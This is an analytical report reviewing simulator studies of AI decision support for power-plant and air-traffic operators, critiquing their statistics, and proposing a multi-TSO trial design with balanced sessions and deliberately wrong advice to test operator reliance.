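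*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the simulator logs of 87 participants. After up to 45 minutes of practical training, each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The table compares groups 3 and 4, which had 21 people each and whose equipment differed only in the AI.

| Scenario | Measures that differed significantly | Main differences with the AI |
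|---|---|---|
| A pressure controller fails | 7 of 12 | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| The nitrogen supply fails | 7 of 12 | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, safer outcomes |
| A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms | 1 of 10 | Participants acknowledged more alarms |

The AI clearly helped in the first two scenarios. In the third, the one significant difference could easily be due to chance, because ten independent tests of a tool with no effect would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Testing only the two easier scenarios would have led to the conclusion that the assistant worked. The share of participants who failed outright did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios.

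The weak result under the alarm flood has other possible explanations. The designers had modelled only part of the plant for that scenario, so the advice was narrower. Everyone also did the scenarios in the same order, so the hardest one came when participants were most tired. With 21 people per group, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit.

### Did the AI reduce workload in Turin?

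*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 of the participants, some with the AI and some without. The AI group's workload ratings were lower on average, but on the NASA-TLX questionnaire only frustration was significantly lower, and the overall score was not. The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness. About as many people in each group recovered the plant.

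The drop in situation awareness is a concern for grid assistants, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured it. They asked questions during each scenario and scored the answers. People without the AI had to say which alarm to check first and why. The questions listed for the AI group included what the assistant's suggestion was about, and some people in that group got the first question as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth. The two groups' scores are therefore not fully comparable. Some participants also found the questions intrusive when they were short of time.

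Pupils widen with mental effort, so some researchers use them to measure workload without asking participants to rate it. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed data from 41 of the participants. Pupils were smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003), while pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The paper describes the pupil result as strong evidence of lower mental load.

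Like the analysis of the 88 attempts, this one treats repeated measurements of the same person as independent. Its 84 residual degrees of freedom (the observations left over for estimating random variation) imply 91 measurements from 41 people, more than two each. With three scenarios per person and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the p-value would rise from 0.003 to about 0.04, and with a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.07. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a p-value of 0.003 would normally mean. Pupils also react to light, and people with the AI spent more time looking at a different part of the screen, so differences in brightness could explain some of the effect.

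These papers analyse overlapping groups from one experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other. The participants were students with an hour's training, who are a poor stand-in for grid operators with fifteen years of experience. Students have few habits to fall back on, so an assistant could help them more than it would help an expert, or they could be worse at spotting its mistakes.

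### Four air traffic controllers in Madrid

CODA, a European research project on air traffic control, had the opposite weakness, with professional participants but only four of them. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presents the results of the project's final simulation, held in Madrid in March 2025.

CODA measures a controller's brain activity with electrodes and combines this with the expected traffic to predict workload and fatigue. When it predicts a problem, it proposes handing some flights to an AI. At the low level of autonomy, the controller must approve each proposal, while at the high level the software hands over the flights without approval and the controller can take them back. People acting as pilots talked to the controllers by radio, and traffic either increased steadily, decreased gradually or came in two sudden peaks.

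Bonelli reports that the controllers' vigilance and situation awareness improved and their stress and fatigue fell. Their mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the flights that the AI was managing. A grid operator who must check each proposed plan would face the same kind of extra work.

On its website, the CODA team instead reports improvements in workload. Its summary covers a workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the final one, which may explain the difference. With only four controllers, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.125, so the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that workload stayed the same.

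CODA did better than the grid studies in testing professionals under heavy and changing traffic, and Turin did better in having enough people to compare groups. A trial for grid operators would need both strengths.

### A trial that several TSOs could run

Such a trial is feasible with about 24 operators, for example eight from each of three TSOs. Each operator would attend two half-day sessions and solve six problems in each, once with the assistant and once without it. No operator would see the same problem twice. To balance the order, the researchers would split the operators into four groups of six, with two from each TSO in every group:

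| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problems 1–6 with the assistant | Problems 7–12 without |
| B | Problems 1–6 without | Problems 7–12 with the assistant |
| C | Problems 7–12 with the assistant | Problems 1–6 without |
| D | Problems 7–12 without | Problems 1–6 with the assistant |

Each problem then appears equally often with and without the assistant, and equally often in the first and second sessions. If operators get faster with practice, as PNNL's engineer did, both conditions benefit equally.

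Half of the problems in each session should be calm, and half should come with extra alarms, phone calls and a forecast that changes midway. Turin's results suggest that the assistant's benefit may disappear under a heavy workload, and only a trial with both kinds of problem can show whether it does.

**Wrong advice.** The assistant would recommend a bad plan in two of the six problems where operators use it, once with an obvious error and once with a subtle one. That error rate is far higher than a TSO would accept in practice, and operators may become suspicious once they catch the first error. The researchers should therefore report the first wrong-advice problem separately. If each operator had a 10% chance of following the wrong advice, at least one would follow it in 92% of studies with 24 operators, compared with 57% of studies with eight. Logging each decision and checking each recommendation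 afterwards would fill in all four cells of the table in the previous section.

If a study pools operators from several TSOs, each operator should work on a model of their own grid, so that they can use what they know to question the advice. The problems would then differ between TSOs, but this matters less when the researchers compare each operator's results with and without the assistant. They should still publish each TSO's results separately, in case the assistant helps at one and not at another. Preparing the assistant for three grids would probably be the largest cost, especially if it is a learned agent that needs new training on each.

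The simplest way to handle repeated tasks is to average each operator's times with the assistant and without it, then analyse the 24 differences. If the assistant saves two minutes on average, and the savings vary between operators with a standard deviation of three minutes, about 20 operators would give an 80% chance of detecting the saving. With eight operators, the average saving would have to be about three and a half minutes for the same chance.

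Operators should fill in the workload questionnaire after both sessions to provide a baseline. Outside researchers should run the sessions, and experts should judge the plans without knowing which came from the assistant. Operators are more likely to take part if their employer never sees their individual results.

The main objection to the trial is that operators are scarce, as PNNL found. The trial needs about 24 working days of operators' time, and TSOs could cover part of this by building the trial into simulator training. If only one TSO takes part, eight operators could still follow the same plan. The results would show only large effects, but other TSOs could add their own results later if the first one publishes its problems and scoring rules.

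### Logs after the trial

The simulator can't show whether operators keep using the assistant once the researchers leave. To measure this, the tool should record, for six months to a year, which plans operators open, adopt, change and reject.

On randomly chosen days, say one in ten, the tool could also prompt operators to save their own plan before it shows its proposals. Engineers could later test both plans against the conditions that occurred. This would take operators a few minutes on those days, but they would still have the tool.

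Although these logs would contain thousands of decisions, most of the limits above would still apply if they came from eight people. The logs would describe those eight people very well, but similar logs from a second control room would be better evidence about operators in general than another year of logs from the first.
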